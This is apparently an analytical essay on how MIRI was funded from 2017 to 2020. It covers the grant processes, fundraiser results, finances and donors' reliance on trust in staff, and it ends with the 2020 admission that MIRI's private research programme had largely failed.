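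SFF ran two rounds in 2020 to advise three funders: Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb and SFF itself. Each round had six recommenders. For every application, a recommender estimated how much good each additional dollar would do, rather than proposing a single sum. That benefit usually falls as an organisation receives more, so a recommender might rate MIRI's first $100,000 very highly but think that anything above $500,000 would do more good elsewhere. The recommenders discussed and revised their estimates. The funders decided how much weight to give each recommender, used a spreadsheet to simulate how the money would be divided, and could adjust the results at the end.

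Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) warns that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion, because the system generally favours organisations that at least one recommender is excited about. As with Open Philanthropy's committee, MIRI could therefore receive a grant even if most of the group had doubts. Four of the six recommenders agreed to be named, including McCaleb, who was also a funder, and Andrew Critch, who had been instrumental in BERI's grants from Tallinn's money. SFF gave no reasons for individual grants and did not say what the recommenders knew about MIRI's private research.

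In that round MIRI received $280,000 from Tallinn, $40,000 from McCaleb and $20,000 from SFF, or $340,000 in all. That total excludes $60,000 that MIRI received on behalf of AI Impacts, a separate project. In December, MIRI (2020) reported a further award of $563,000 and put its support from SFF for the year at $903,000, which is the sum of the $340,000 and the $563,000.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists only $543,000 for MIRI in the second half of the year, all from Tallinn, which leaves a discrepancy of $20,000. The difference may be a grant that SFF left off the list, since it noted that it might add grants later and that funders could make others without listing them.

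In the second round, any recommender could veto the group's endorsement of a grant, and none vetoed MIRI's. Tallinn gave more in that round to CHAI than to MIRI. CHAI, the Berkeley centre that Larks had chosen over MIRI, received $779,000. Without the recommenders' reasons, it is unclear whether CHAI's published research explains the larger grant.

| Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | February 2019 | $2,112,500 over two years |
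| Open Philanthropy, addition to the same grant | November 2019 | $540,000 |
| BERI | 2019 | $600,000 |
| Open Philanthropy and other funders | February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years |
| BERI | 2020 | $300,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2020 | $100,000 |
| SFF, Tallinn and McCaleb | First half of 2020 | $340,000 |
| SFF process | Second half of 2020 | $563,000, as reported by MIRI |

These grants total about $12.3 million, and Open Philanthropy's two awards account for more than four-fifths of that. Only the Long-Term Future Fund, which made the smallest grant, published a detailed explanation for its decision.

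### The public fundraisers

MIRI's appeals to individual donors did much less well in these years. The 2018 fundraiser brought in less than half as much as the one before it. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reports a final total of $951,817 from 348 donors. MIRI (2018) explained that the first target would cover its expected costs for the next year, and the second would let its income keep pace with faster growth. The fundraiser passed the first target but missed the second. It was a fairly small part of MIRI's income, since MIRI (2018) had already raised about $4.3 million that year before the fundraiser opened.

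MIRI raised about $600,000 in 2019, well short of its $1 million goal, according to its *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*. The reported fall in the number of donors is overstated because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person, and significantly more people gave anonymously that year, perhaps because of new privacy laws.

Much of the fall in the amount also came from a drop in matching funds. Matching provided about 37% of the 2018 total, including $229,000 from a campaign organised by the poker player Dan Smith. Donors themselves gave about $600,000 that year. In 2019 Facebook matched $45,915, which leaves at most about $555,000 from donors, and probably somewhat less because some employers also matched gifts. Donors' own giving therefore fell much less than the totals suggest. Matching can also persuade people to give, so the drop in matching may explain some of the remaining fall.

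MIRI listed its disclosure policy among eight possible causes of the poor result in 2019. Several donors had told Colm Ó Riain, who ran its fundraising, that they disagreed with the policy or did not have enough information to compare MIRI with other charities. This is direct evidence that the policy cost MIRI some donations, though MIRI did not say how many donors told him this or how much they would have given.

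The other causes had little to do with secrecy. Some donors said they were waiting for the price of the cryptocurrency Ether to recover. Some had changed when they gave because of a change in US tax law. Others had given early because MIRI had encouraged them to, or had left well-paid jobs to work directly on the problems they used to fund. Some may have thought that MIRI had less use for their money now that it had grown. Chance also played a part, since one to four large donors strongly affected the total each year, and nobody gave more than $100,000 in the 2019 fundraiser.

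MIRI held no winter fundraiser in 2020. It said that its research was in transition, that it had already received strong support that year, and that it would make its case to donors when its plans were firmer. It did not hold one again until 2025, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*.

### Income and spending from 2017 to 2020

The table shows MIRI's total contributions and spending alongside Open Philanthropy's payments and the fundraiser totals that MIRI reported, all in millions of dollars. The contributions and spending come from MIRI's tax filings, which ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects.

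| Year | Contributions | Spending | Paid by Open Philanthropy | Year-end fundraiser | Net assets at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5.85 | 2.12 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 5.52 | 3.66 | 1.40 | 0.95 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | 4.55 | 6.05 | at least 2.31 | 0.60 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.63 | 7.72 | 4.38 | none | 9.56 |

Spending more than tripled in three years, mostly because MIRI hired more people. Its payroll rose from about $1.2 million in 2017 to $4.1 million in 2020. By December 2019 it had added eight research staff in two years, close to the goal of ten it set in 2017. It expected a ninth in February, which would bring the research team to 20, and planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

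MIRI spent more than it had forecast in both 2019 and 2020. It had expected to spend between $4.4 million and $5.5 million in 2019 but spent about $6 million. This was about $1.3 million more than it took in, so it drew on its savings. Its best estimate for 2020 was $6.8 million, but moving staff out of Berkeley and taking other precautions during the pandemic pushed the total higher.

Contributions fell by about 18% in 2019, the first full year of the policy, but rose in 2020 to their highest level in the table, so MIRI could pay for the growth it had planned. It also came to depend much more on Open Philanthropy, whose payments equalled 38% of MIRI's spending in 2018 and 57% in 2020.

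Donors other than Open Philanthropy gave about $4.1 million in 2018 and no more than about $2.2 million in 2019. In December 2020, MIRI counted about $2 million from them for that year, including $903,000 through SFF. Based on the tax filing, the total may have been as much as $3.2 million, perhaps because of gifts late in the year or differences in when the accounts recorded the grants. Either way, these donors gave less than they had in 2018, while Open Philanthropy gave more. Open Philanthropy did not say whether it was making up for the decline.

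A few very large gifts make it hard to tell how much the policy contributed to this decline. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists two anonymous Ether investors, one who gave in 2017 and another who gave in 2018, each contributing at least $500,000. Losing one such donor would cost MIRI about as much as losing everyone who gave to the 2019 fundraiser, and a donor could stop giving because they objected to the secrecy or because they had less cryptocurrency to give.

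## Trust in MIRI's leaders as a reason to give

Open Philanthropy's committee did not explain its votes, but some other donors wrote that trust in the people at MIRI was a reason they gave. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who knew many of MIRI's staff, and Oliver Habryka, one of the unpaid managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, explained this most fully.

### Mowshowitz's private information

Mowshowitz gave MIRI $10,000 in December 2017 and published his reasons. MIRI was already keeping its newest research private, though it did not make this its general policy until a year later. He called MIRI the best place he knew to give money "by a wide margin". He based this view partly on information he could not share, some of it because it was confidential, and said only that on balance it counted in MIRI's favour.

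Mowshowitz knew Yudkowsky and Soares personally and trusted them "to do what they believe is best" to make AI safe. Sincere people can still choose the wrong research. To judge their choices, he had MIRI's papers, many of which he had read and thought excellent.

He disclosed that most of his friends belonged to the rationality community, a group interested in clear thinking that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. He had met his wife at one of its meetups, was friends with several people at MIRI and had once run a strategy meeting for them. He thought these ties might well have biased him, but pointed out that people also get private information through such ties. A stranger reading his post therefore couldn't separate the information from the bias.

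Mowshowitz gave the money directly, without matching or conditions, as a costly signal that he had thought hard about the question. He argued that a small donor's gift does good mostly through what other people learn from it. Giving away $10,000 is good evidence that a donor is sincere, but a mistaken donor can be just as sincere.

The work Mowshowitz valued most was functional decision theory, which he said had helped him make decisions in his own life. A commenter replied with a counterexample based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The commenter imagined a large tournament in which players don't know whom they are facing and nearly all of them follow an earlier version of MIRI's theory. These players cooperate because each reasons that its opponent probably thinks the same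 way. One player follows the conventional theory, betrays everyone and gets the highest score. Mowshowitz answered that the others had still chosen correctly, because their aim was to score well, not to beat anyone. Readers could debate the theory because MIRI had published it, which was not true of the research in its 2017 programme.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, did not fully endorse MIRI's work, but he gave in 2016 partly because he thought MIRI was putting more emphasis on explaining it well. Two years later MIRI made explanation a low priority, which removed that reason, though a donor who relied on the character of the staff could go on giving as before.

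### Habryka's case for MIRI

Habryka wrote his case for MIRI after the policy had begun. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains 21 grants, including an unrestricted $50,000 to MIRI. The fund's managers scored the applications, mostly independently, before discussing them. Whoever was most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation, so Habryka's account is an advocate's case rather than the group's average view.

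He thought MIRI was trying to do for intelligent agents what Turing, Shannon and von Neumann had done in their fields, by creating a basic theory that makes sense of many phenomena. He believed it was making real progress, though he wasn't sure how fast. Logical induction had surprised him. He was unsure whether it would be useful, but he took it as some evidence that methods like MIRI's could make progress at all, which he had long doubted.

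Most of his other reasons concerned MIRI's people. The core staff had worked on alignment when it offered little money, status or social stability, which he saw as a strong sign of integrity. He judged the staff exceptionally competent. The programmers included Edward Kmett and early employees of several good start-ups, and he rated the operations team the best of any organisation he had dealt with. He credited MIRI with projects that taught people to reason well, such as LessWrong, and considered these among the main reasons a community concerned with threats to humanity existed. He also listed other supporters whose judgement he trusted.

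Habryka also concluded from the staff's early work on alignment that when MIRI did something odd and he could not see why it was a good idea, "they will often still be correct to do it". He counted this as a reason to fund MIRI even where he had no view about a project. He did not mention the disclosure policy, but it was an obvious example of an odd choice, and MIRI had announced it only four months before the fund paid the grant.

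### Why the grant was small

Habryka wrote that he had a lot of trust in MIRI's decisions, but he recommended only $50,000 for MIRI out of the $875,150 the fund gave out that round. He explained that MIRI's finances were solid, so an extra dollar would do less there than elsewhere. He added that he would have thought very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars to give away each year.

A larger grant in the same round supports this explanation. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and worked with MIRI on its events for programmers, received $150,000, three times as much as MIRI. Habryka had serious doubts about CFAR because its founding staff had left or stepped back, and he expected organisations to get much worse when that happened. But CFAR had skipped its last fundraiser and might have had to dismiss many of its employees. He recommended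 the larger grant because CFAR needed the money more, even though he trusted it less than MIRI.

He was not sure this was the right way to decide. He expected a few projects to do far more good than the rest because of things that stay constant over a project's life, such as its core staff, philosophy and choice of problem. If one project initially does 100 units of good per dollar and another does 10, the first remains the better choice until an extra dollar does less than a tenth of the good it did at the start. By this reasoning, a donor should keep giving to the best groups long after they have met their basic needs.

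Habryka also gave reasons against doing so. He could not say with much confidence which projects were the exceptional ones. Funders would learn more about which groups were good if they spread money widely. A group with too much money might hire too many people, lose its focus or attract people who wanted to exploit it. He ended up "confused" about how much more to give MIRI. The argument for giving more depends heavily on recognising the best group, which the disclosure policy had made harder.

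### What each reason can show

Habryka's reasons are evidence for quite different things.

| Reason | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early work on alignment, against the incentives | The staff are sincere and will probably report their results honestly | Whether their approach will work |
| Skilled programmers and operations staff | MIRI can carry out its plans | Whether the plans are worth carrying out |
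| Logical induction | MIRI can solve hard problems of that kind | Whether this ability extends to a different kind of research |
| LessWrong and similar projects | MIRI can interest and teach people | Whether it can solve technical problems |
| Other funders' support | Whatever those funders had found out | How much of it they had checked for themselves |

A research programme needs both a sound direction and a team able to pursue it. In a hypothetical case, a donor who gives the direction a 0.1 probability of being sound and the team a 0.5 probability of being able to pursue it should expect success with a probability of 0.05. Complete confidence in the team raises this to 0.1. More praise for the staff can't raise it further, unless their quality is also a reason to think they chose the right direction.

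Habryka's conclusion about odd choices could supply that reason. MIRI had taken the dangers of advanced AI seriously when very few people did, and by 2019 several leading institutions had teams working on them. MIRI had shown good judgement as well as character, but the judgement was about which problem mattered. Many of the people who later agreed with MIRI about the problem, including Open Philanthropy's advisers, disagreed with it about the method.

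People may hold an unpopular view for years because they have better foresight than others or because they are less swayed by other people's opinions. The second trait helps when they are right but does harm when they are wrong. A donor would have to list all of MIRI's odd choices, including the failures, to learn how often they turned out well. Habryka mentioned only successes. He was also willing to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt when he didn't understand a choice, which makes it hard for a bad choice to count against MIRI.

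Readers discussing that round argued about how to treat odd proposals, though they had other grants in mind. One thought funders should be especially sure of their reasons before funding a proposal that looks absurd from outside. The same reader defended the feeling that something is weird, saying it protects people from joining cults and from other bad ideas they can't yet argue against. Habryka replied that weirdness was a poor guide to a project's value in either direction. This is consistent with what he wrote about MIRI, where he gave weight to who was making the odd choice and not to its oddness.

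Elsewhere in the same report, Habryka judged a researcher separately from his research topic. Alex Turner, a doctoral student, received $30,000 to study how to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka doubted that this topic would lead to much, and asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of how Turner worked rather than of the topic. Even so, Habryka would probably not have recommended the grant, or not as much, if researchers he trusted had not been excited about the topic. Those researchers could read Turner's work, whereas the people best placed to give such an opinion on the 2017 programme worked at MIRI.

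### The fund's other grants to MIRI

The fund made one grant to MIRI in the summer before the policy and three much smaller ones under it. Those three totaled $190,000, about a fortieth of what Open Philanthropy and its partners awarded MIRI in 2020. They matter here mainly because the fund's managers published their reasons for making them.

| Paid | Amount | Who made the case | Stated reason or purpose |
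|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | $488,994 | Nick Beckstead | Chiefly organisational improvements, according to MIRI |
| November 2018 | $40,000 | Five managers jointly | A promising approach to alignment |
| March 2019 | $50,000 | Oliver Habryka | The staff, past results and other supporters |
| April 2020 | $100,000 | Helen Toner | Track record, recent hires and a philosophy paper |

The grant of November 2018 was the one most clearly meant for the private research. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018), MIRI wanted the money to pursue the directions in its "recent update", and the fund's managers believed this was one promising approach but did not say why. They had run a very short application process to finish before the December giving season, and paid the grant about a week after MIRI announced the policy. MIRI's grant was the largest of the five in that round.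 The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (2018) lists Habryka and Toner among the five managers, so both had already backed MIRI once when they wrote their cases in 2019 and 2020.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), Toner wrote that MIRI was hard to evaluate because much of its research was not public. She found its public work hard to evaluate too, because it did not fit neatly into an existing discipline and its importance depended on guesses about how AI would develop. She still thought there was enough evidence of good work to justify a grant, citing the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires and signs that established outside reviewers thought highly of what MIRI could produce. Her main example was the decision theory paper that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted. MIRI had suggested that Larks mention the same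 paper in his review a few months earlier.

Commenters questioned this example when the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) reposted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum. One objected that a single accepted paper in presumably a couple of years was an extremely low bar, which many doctoral students meet by themselves. Others replied that the journal ranked fourth among general philosophy journals in one poll and seemed to accept only about 5% of submissions. The critic answered that Berkeley's computer science doctoral students typically publish at their field's top conferences, which accept perhaps a quarter of submissions. On those figures the journal might be five times as hard to get into, but the critic still didn't think one paper should count for much, given MIRI's size. Another commenter suspected that students publish in top venues less often in philosophy than in computer science,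 which would make the comparison unfair to MIRI.

The paper does show that MIRI's staff could persuade demanding strangers when they tried. But the journal's reviewers judged an argument about rational choice and would have had no reason to consider whether MIRI could find an alternative to gradient descent.

In the same report, Matt Wage, another manager, recommended $68,200 for Rethink Priorities, a research group that planned to study nuclear weapons and AI arms control. One of his reasons was that the group published its work, so it would be "pretty clear" whether the research was good. This would help the group learn faster what was useful, and donors learn faster whether to stop funding it. The fund had no similar way to learn from its grant to MIRI.

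### The case for backing people

Before research has results, a funder can judge only the problem, the plan and the people, and the plan may not last long. Investors often judge young companies by their founders for this reason, since a good team may build a better product if the first one fails and a weak team can waste a good idea. MIRI had already moved from public advocacy to mathematics, and had started and then largely dropped a machine-learning agenda. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post had watched MIRI's strategy change as AI changed and found this reassuring.

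Trust in the staff can therefore make up for some uncertainty about the direction. People who care more about the outcome than about their reputations should notice when a programme is failing and try something else, so their donors are funding a series of attempts and don't need the present one to succeed. This is probably the best argument for giving to MIRI on trust. It also makes honesty much more important than it first appears, because a team has to admit failure to itself before it can change course. Larks agreed that moral reliability would help but did not think donors could count on it in MIRI's case.

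The commenter who liked MIRI's changes of strategy also thought funders were biased against groups like it. A funder who is unsure what alignment needs can always pay for something general that "builds the field", because a general plan is hard to prove wrong. MIRI had committed to particular assumptions that might be wrong, but the commenter argued that somebody had to make a plan specific enough to fail. If funders do avoid such plans, donors who trust the planners can correct for the bias by giving to them.

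Habryka also defended a $28,000 grant to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky, to participants in mathematics competitions. A reader had objected that a fund which promised to make donations as effective as possible needed a high standard of evidence. Habryka answered that grantmakers should support whatever they think will be most effective, and should not limit themselves to evidence that is easy to explain to others. People who have worked with someone for years do know things about them that an application form would not reveal.

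The comparison with start-ups is weaker when outsiders can't see the product. Investors can usually see what a start-up has built before investing more, and its customers eventually decide whether the product is any good. Foundations that choose scientists instead of projects can read what those scientists have published before renewing their support. MIRI's donors also decided each year whether to give again, but for the 2017 programme they had little new to judge by except the staff and what the staff said.

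### Who relied on whom

Habryka's list of MIRI's supporters included Open Philanthropy, BERI, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, along with smaller donors he trusted. He added that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom advised MIRI. He also mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, whose perspectives he found interesting but whom he didn't necessarily trust.

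Some of the funders on the list were connected, so their decisions may not have been entirely separate judgements. BERI's grants came from Tallinn's money, and its founder, Andrew Critch, had previously worked at MIRI. He probably knew more about MIRI than most funders did, but he was not an outsider. Longterm Wiki reproduces a June 2018 grant page on which Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for the Future of Life Institute. This shows that the two were already connected, but not that the institute took its opinion of MIRI from Open Philanthropy.

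Open Philanthropy, whose support for MIRI Habryka cited as outside evidence, was connected to his own Long-Term Future Fund through Beckstead. Beckstead led Open Philanthropy's 2016 investigation of MIRI, and he alone chose the Long-Term Future Fund's grants in July 2018, as the EA Meta Fund's *July 2018* (2018) explains. He then handed over to the new managers but stayed on as an adviser, with his own column in the spreadsheet they used to score applications in early 2019. It is unclear whether he scored MIRI.

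The fund relied on MIRI's judgement as well. In the 2019 round, another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 each for three people doing independent deconfusion research, and wrote that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of their work. A MIRI researcher had also recommended one of the three. This was reasonable, since few other people could have judged such research, but it meant MIRI helped set the standard for the kind of work it did. Tallinn later became a donor to the fund too. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported in *July 2021* that it had received $675,000 from him, too late to have affected the grants to MIRI.

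The invented example of 1,000 research groups, 300 of them productive, shows why these connections matter. Suppose an inspector approves 60% of productive groups and 10% of unproductive ones. One approval then raises the estimated probability that a group is productive from 0.30 to 0.72, just as a strong paper did. If three funders inspect the group separately and all approve, the estimate rises to 0.99, because about 65 productive groups and fewer than one unproductive group would pass all three inspections. If only one funder inspects the group and the other two copy its decision, the estimate stays at 0.72. If each of the other two is equally likely to inspect or to copy, it is about 0.85. A donor who sees only three names on a list can't tell which estimate to use.

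Open Philanthropy had carried out the most thorough known inspection of MIRI's research, but that inspection covered agent foundations. Open Philanthropy also remained sceptical of the research even as it gave the money, which Habryka did not mention in his list of supporters. None of the funders he listed published an assessment of the 2017 programme.

When a commenter suggested that the fund's managers probably all knew the same people, Habryka replied that the fund had chosen them because their networks did not overlap. He also saw value in several independent funders considering the same applications. Managers with different acquaintances can find good applicants whom the others would miss, and can check one another's impressions of somebody's character. But their different networks help much less in judging research that few people outside MIRI have read. People who had known Soares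 for years could agree that he was honest without learning anything about his ideas on optimisation.

Relying on others also saves donors a lot of work. Habryka estimated that vetting an unfamiliar applicant properly took at least five extra hours, and often ten. Dewey's study of agent foundations had taken far longer. Few donors could do that for every group they considered, but they could ask each supporter what it had read and whose opinion it had used, then count how many had evaluated the group themselves.

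In 2017 Mowshowitz worried about a few large funders having too much influence, because he thought very large funds could distort the decisions of everyone who hoped to receive them. So he praised what he described as Open Philanthropy's principle of never paying more than half of any organisation's budget. By 2020 Open Philanthropy's payments came to more than half of MIRI's spending.

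## From steady progress to failure, 2019 to 2020

Donors who gave because they trusted MIRI's staff were relying on them to admit it if the 2017 programme went badly, and the staff did so in December 2020. Before that, the best public evidence was a researcher's answers to questions online and a progress report in MIRI's fundraising post, which appeared within two weeks of each other in late 2019.

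### What a staff member could say

In November 2019, Buck Shlegeris took questions from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* ("ask me anything"). His answers ran to over 12,000 words, according to MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019). He spoke for himself and did not clear them with colleagues. At MIRI, he spent about half his time on technical work, mostly the private research, and the rest on recruiting and outreach.

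Very few of those words described the private research. Shlegeris wrote that it involved "thinking about various kinds of math and implementing things related to the math". He said he was also learning more Haskell and trying to design good abstractions, and had recently had to think about his code's performance. He warned that there were many questions about the work that he couldn't answer. Readers mostly asked about other things, such as careers, decision theory and hiring.

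When a reader asked for the general motivation behind MIRI's approach, Shlegeris answered that nobody would be able to interpret systems built with ordinary machine learning, and that their goals might shift as they improved themselves. He did not think better tools for inspecting or testing such systems would fix this. The only hope he saw was for people to understand much more clearly what they were doing when they built powerful AI. A reader pointed out that this was a reason to want a different approach, but did not describe one or explain why it could work. MIRI was keeping that description private, so outsiders could assess only the motivation for its approach.

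Shlegeris said he had joined MIRI without a strong view of his own about why its research made sense. He had tried to judge the research from what was online and thought he had done it badly. He took the job because Soares had impressed him with his thoughts on computer science and physics, Yudkowsky seemed very intelligent from his writing, and Shlegeris's experience with functional programming suited him to MIRI. By 2019 he had worked on the research himself and still went back and forth on whether to stop worrying about whether MIRI's directions were good and do as much as he could, or to spend more time evaluating them.

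MIRI had nearly 20 researchers by then, but they may have been a weaker check on the quality of the private work than a donor might have hoped. If others had joined for similar reasons, much of their initial confidence came from the same two people donors already trusted.

Another reader asked whether the lack of outside criticism would harm the research. Shlegeris worried very little about losing criticism from people who wouldn't engage deeply with the work. Physicists had had a long time to learn which kinds of argument go wrong, he wrote, but alignment had no research community like that. He also wrote that MIRI rarely changed its strategy after talking to well-informed people who disagreed, such as Christiano, although individual researchers often changed their minds. Shlegeris was more concerned about losing help, because Christiano had contributed significantly to MIRI's research and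 MIRI now had less access to his ideas.

He accepted that by engaging less with critics MIRI was probably increasing the chance that it was "barking completely up the wrong tree", but he thought the risk was worth taking. He argued that informed critics seldom changed MIRI's strategy. That doesn't show the critics were wrong, and he acknowledged that they might have had little effect because MIRI was "totally confused" about how to think about the subject.

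Secrecy at other organisations made such exchanges even harder. Shlegeris described a recent conversation with a safety researcher at another organisation in which each knew things from work that they couldn't tell the other. One of them compared the pair to people sliding on ice who had pushed away from each other and could no longer correct each other's course.

In November 2018 Shlegeris had forecast that MIRI would probably hire about ten engineers over the next year. A reader later counted two, Kmett and Payor. Shlegeris said the figure was around five, so he had been wrong by a factor of two. He had come to think that small differences in competence made large differences in output, and that MIRI had to be pickier. The code used unusual Haskell abstractions, which helped programmers who understood them but hindered those who had trouble learning them. Engineers also had little management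 and needed to understand the whole project to decide what to work on. MIRI had hoped in 2018 that the new programme would be easier to hire for, but it still needed unusual people.

A reader also asked whether the policy had affected donations. Shlegeris said the effect was unclear and that he was somewhat surprised more people hadn't stopped giving. Two weeks later MIRI opened the fundraiser that fell well short of its goal.

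### The progress report of December 2019

The post that opened that MIRI fundraiser included a short report from Soares on the 2017 programme. He wrote that progress in 2019 had been "slower than expected" but that he had "a sense of steady progress", meaning that he felt a little less confused each week. He and other researchers would get stuck on something they wanted to do, study the problem for hours and then realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly.

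He gave an example of this, which he admitted was extremely abstract. The researchers might notice that the right tool for three apparently dissimilar problems was order theory, the branch of mathematics that studies relations such as "is at least as large as" and "is contained in". Different parts of their theory would then turn out to be the same, and the whole would become simpler. He did not name the three problems.

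Mathematicians often make progress this way, but people working on a mistaken theory can also find that its parts fit together better every month, and it would feel much the same to them. Soares's experience was evidence that the researchers were learning something, but a donor could not tell from it whether what they were learning would help align an AI system.

Soares hoped this work would lead to results on the main obstacles to alignment, and expected to see them "reasonably soon". So far he was disappointed, because he had spent more time than he expected clearing up his own confusions and strengthening his frameworks, and had thought more exciting results would come sooner. He added that such research often goes years between sizeable results and then sometimes moves surprisingly fast. He thought MIRI was "on a productive track".

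MIRI concluded that the work was still very worthwhile and that more staff time would speed it up. It planned to keep hiring at about the same rate. Its latest recruits included Jeremy Schlatter, an engineer who had contributed to OpenAI's program for playing the video game *Dota 2*. Another recruit, Hubinger, came with his own public research agenda and did not join the 2017 programme.

The case for hiring was weaker than MIRI made it sound. Its research team had doubled in two years, but progress had been slower than expected. New staff take time to become useful, so this doesn't show that hiring had failed. But Soares had argued in 2018 that some confusions can be cleared up only after others, in which case extra people may not help much.

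A reader of the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether MIRI was likely to receive any large grants that it knew of. MIRI (2019) replied that its reserve estimates included every grant it was very likely to get, but none whose approval, size or structure was uncertain. Two months later, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million.

### The statement of December 2020

Bourgon's review of 2020 for MIRI quoted Soares at length and gave the organisation's fullest account of how the 2017 programme had ended. Soares wrote that the private research he was most excited about had tried to develop "new pragmatically-feasible foundations for alignable AI" that did not depend on machine learning by gradient descent. That meant finding another practical way to build AI, one that would produce systems people could align.

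He wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not claim that the approach had been proved impossible or had produced nothing, but he did not list its results. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether MIRI had found interesting results that were no use for alignment or had found nothing interesting. In its newsletter, MIRI put it more mildly, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected" and saying that it was scaling the research back.

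Soares did not know why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried out a sound plan badly, in which case a better team could try again. The domain might be inherently difficult, in which case a new team should expect the same slow progress. Or the underlying theory might be flawed, in which case other researchers should avoid it, and Dewey's doubts about whether such theory would apply to real AI systems would look stronger. Outsiders who had read the research might have helped MIRI decide between these explanations.

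Part of the reason for giving up was that Soares thought the work was moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment seemed. He wrote that the field had a deadline, so a team progressing too slowly should switch to something with a real chance of influencing how people build the first AGI systems. A hypothetical programme that needs another 25 years would be worth continuing if AGI were 40 years away, but would finish too late if AGI were 15 years away. Soares did not say when he expected AGI or how long the programme would have needed. MIRI later wrote that it had gone "all-in" on these directions before concluding that they were progressing too slowly to offer significant hope.

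By MIRI's reasoning in 2018, a leaked theory could do less harm if AGI was close. If MIRI now expected AGI too soon for the programme to succeed, it also had less reason to keep the programme private. The review contained no plan to publish the research, perhaps because some staff were still trying to rescue it.

Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory and thought that someone might save the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in MIRI's approach. But this would take time away from the search for better plans, so only some of the programme's staff continued with it. Others turned to different experiments, and some left because MIRI was moving away from the work they were best suited to. MIRI did not say how many people were in each group. Only a year earlier, Shlegeris had suggested that programmers who liked functional programming might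 take a Haskell job elsewhere in case MIRI wanted to hire them later, though he felt awkward about giving advice aimed at a single employer.

The pandemic seems to have helped MIRI reach its decision. Many of its researchers spent 2020 living and working together in small quarantine groups in fairly rural places. MIRI reported that coordination felt faster there. It also reported that researchers tried harder to run experiments that could settle important questions, and that they changed direction more often. It counted the move away from the 2017 programme as the biggest of these changes of direction. MIRI might therefore have dropped the programme earlier if its researchers had worked this way before.

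MIRI compared the new arrangement to small research retreats, where it had often noticed unusually productive conversations. It acknowledged that much of the energy at these retreats presumably came from their novelty and short length. The same could be true of the closed retreats it had cited in 2018 as evidence that privacy helped researchers think.

After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and did not expect their next projects to resemble the work that was popular elsewhere. Their pessimism is reasonable if the 2017 programme failed because alignment is extremely hard, since that would hurt everyone's chances. But if MIRI had misjudged its own theory for three years, it had some reason to be less sure of its judgement of other theories.

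MIRI was considering housing a range of approaches, committing to a new one after a period of exploration, or reusing ideas from the 2017 programme in another form. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021 and described its funding situation as good. Because Open Philanthropy's grant was not tied to a project, MIRI could use its second year to look for a new plan.

### The public research of the same years

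MIRI did publish some research between 2018 and 2020, mostly from outside the 2017 programme. It added several subsections to "Embedded Agency" in 2020. Garrabrant thought that *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and co-authors, was about as important as "Embedded Agency" in explaining the main difficulties of alignment. The paper distinguished whether developers are training a system towards the right goal (outer alignment) from whether the trained system pursues that goal (inner alignment). Shlegeris said the distinction had made his concerns much clearer.

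Besides infra-Bayesianism, the public work of 2020 that most interested MIRI was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way to think about agency. The usual model starts with an agent and an environment that exchange information through a fixed channel. In Garrabrant's framework, one can draw the boundary between them in different ways, so one could treat a company as a single agent or as many.

Infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner gives more weight to the hypotheses that predict events best, but the usual guarantees of success assume that one of its hypotheses is true. An agent smaller than the world around it can't count on this, because an exact model of the world would not fit inside it.

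MIRI warned that its public work was generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". The 2017 programme had been its largest focus, and most of its other research was private too. MIRI continued to work on agent foundations despite the programme's failure.

Outsiders could at least follow how researchers changed their minds about public work. Around December 2018, Abram Demski turned away from what he called the "classical decision-theory" mindset, which treats learning and decision-making as separate problems. He began spending more time on theories of learning, as Kosoy did, and wrote up some of his reasons, so anyone who disagreed could read them and reply. When Soares and Yudkowsky changed their minds about the 2017 programme, outsiders got only a few paragraphs of explanation.

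### What a funder could have learned earlier

Funders could not check the private research, but they could compare some of MIRI's forecasts with what happened.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | About ten new research staff in two years | Eight joined, and a ninth was due two months later |
| November 2018 | The new research would not "die soon" | Soares and Yudkowsky stopped focusing on it about two years later |
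| November 2018 | A paper on the tiling problem soon, or at least eventually | It was not among the major publications MIRI listed for 2019 |
| November 2018 | About ten new engineers within a year | About five joined |
| December 2019 | More exciting results "reasonably soon" | MIRI reported "limited progress" in 2020 |
| December 2019 | About ten more research staff by the end of 2021 | Some research staff were leaving by December 2020 |

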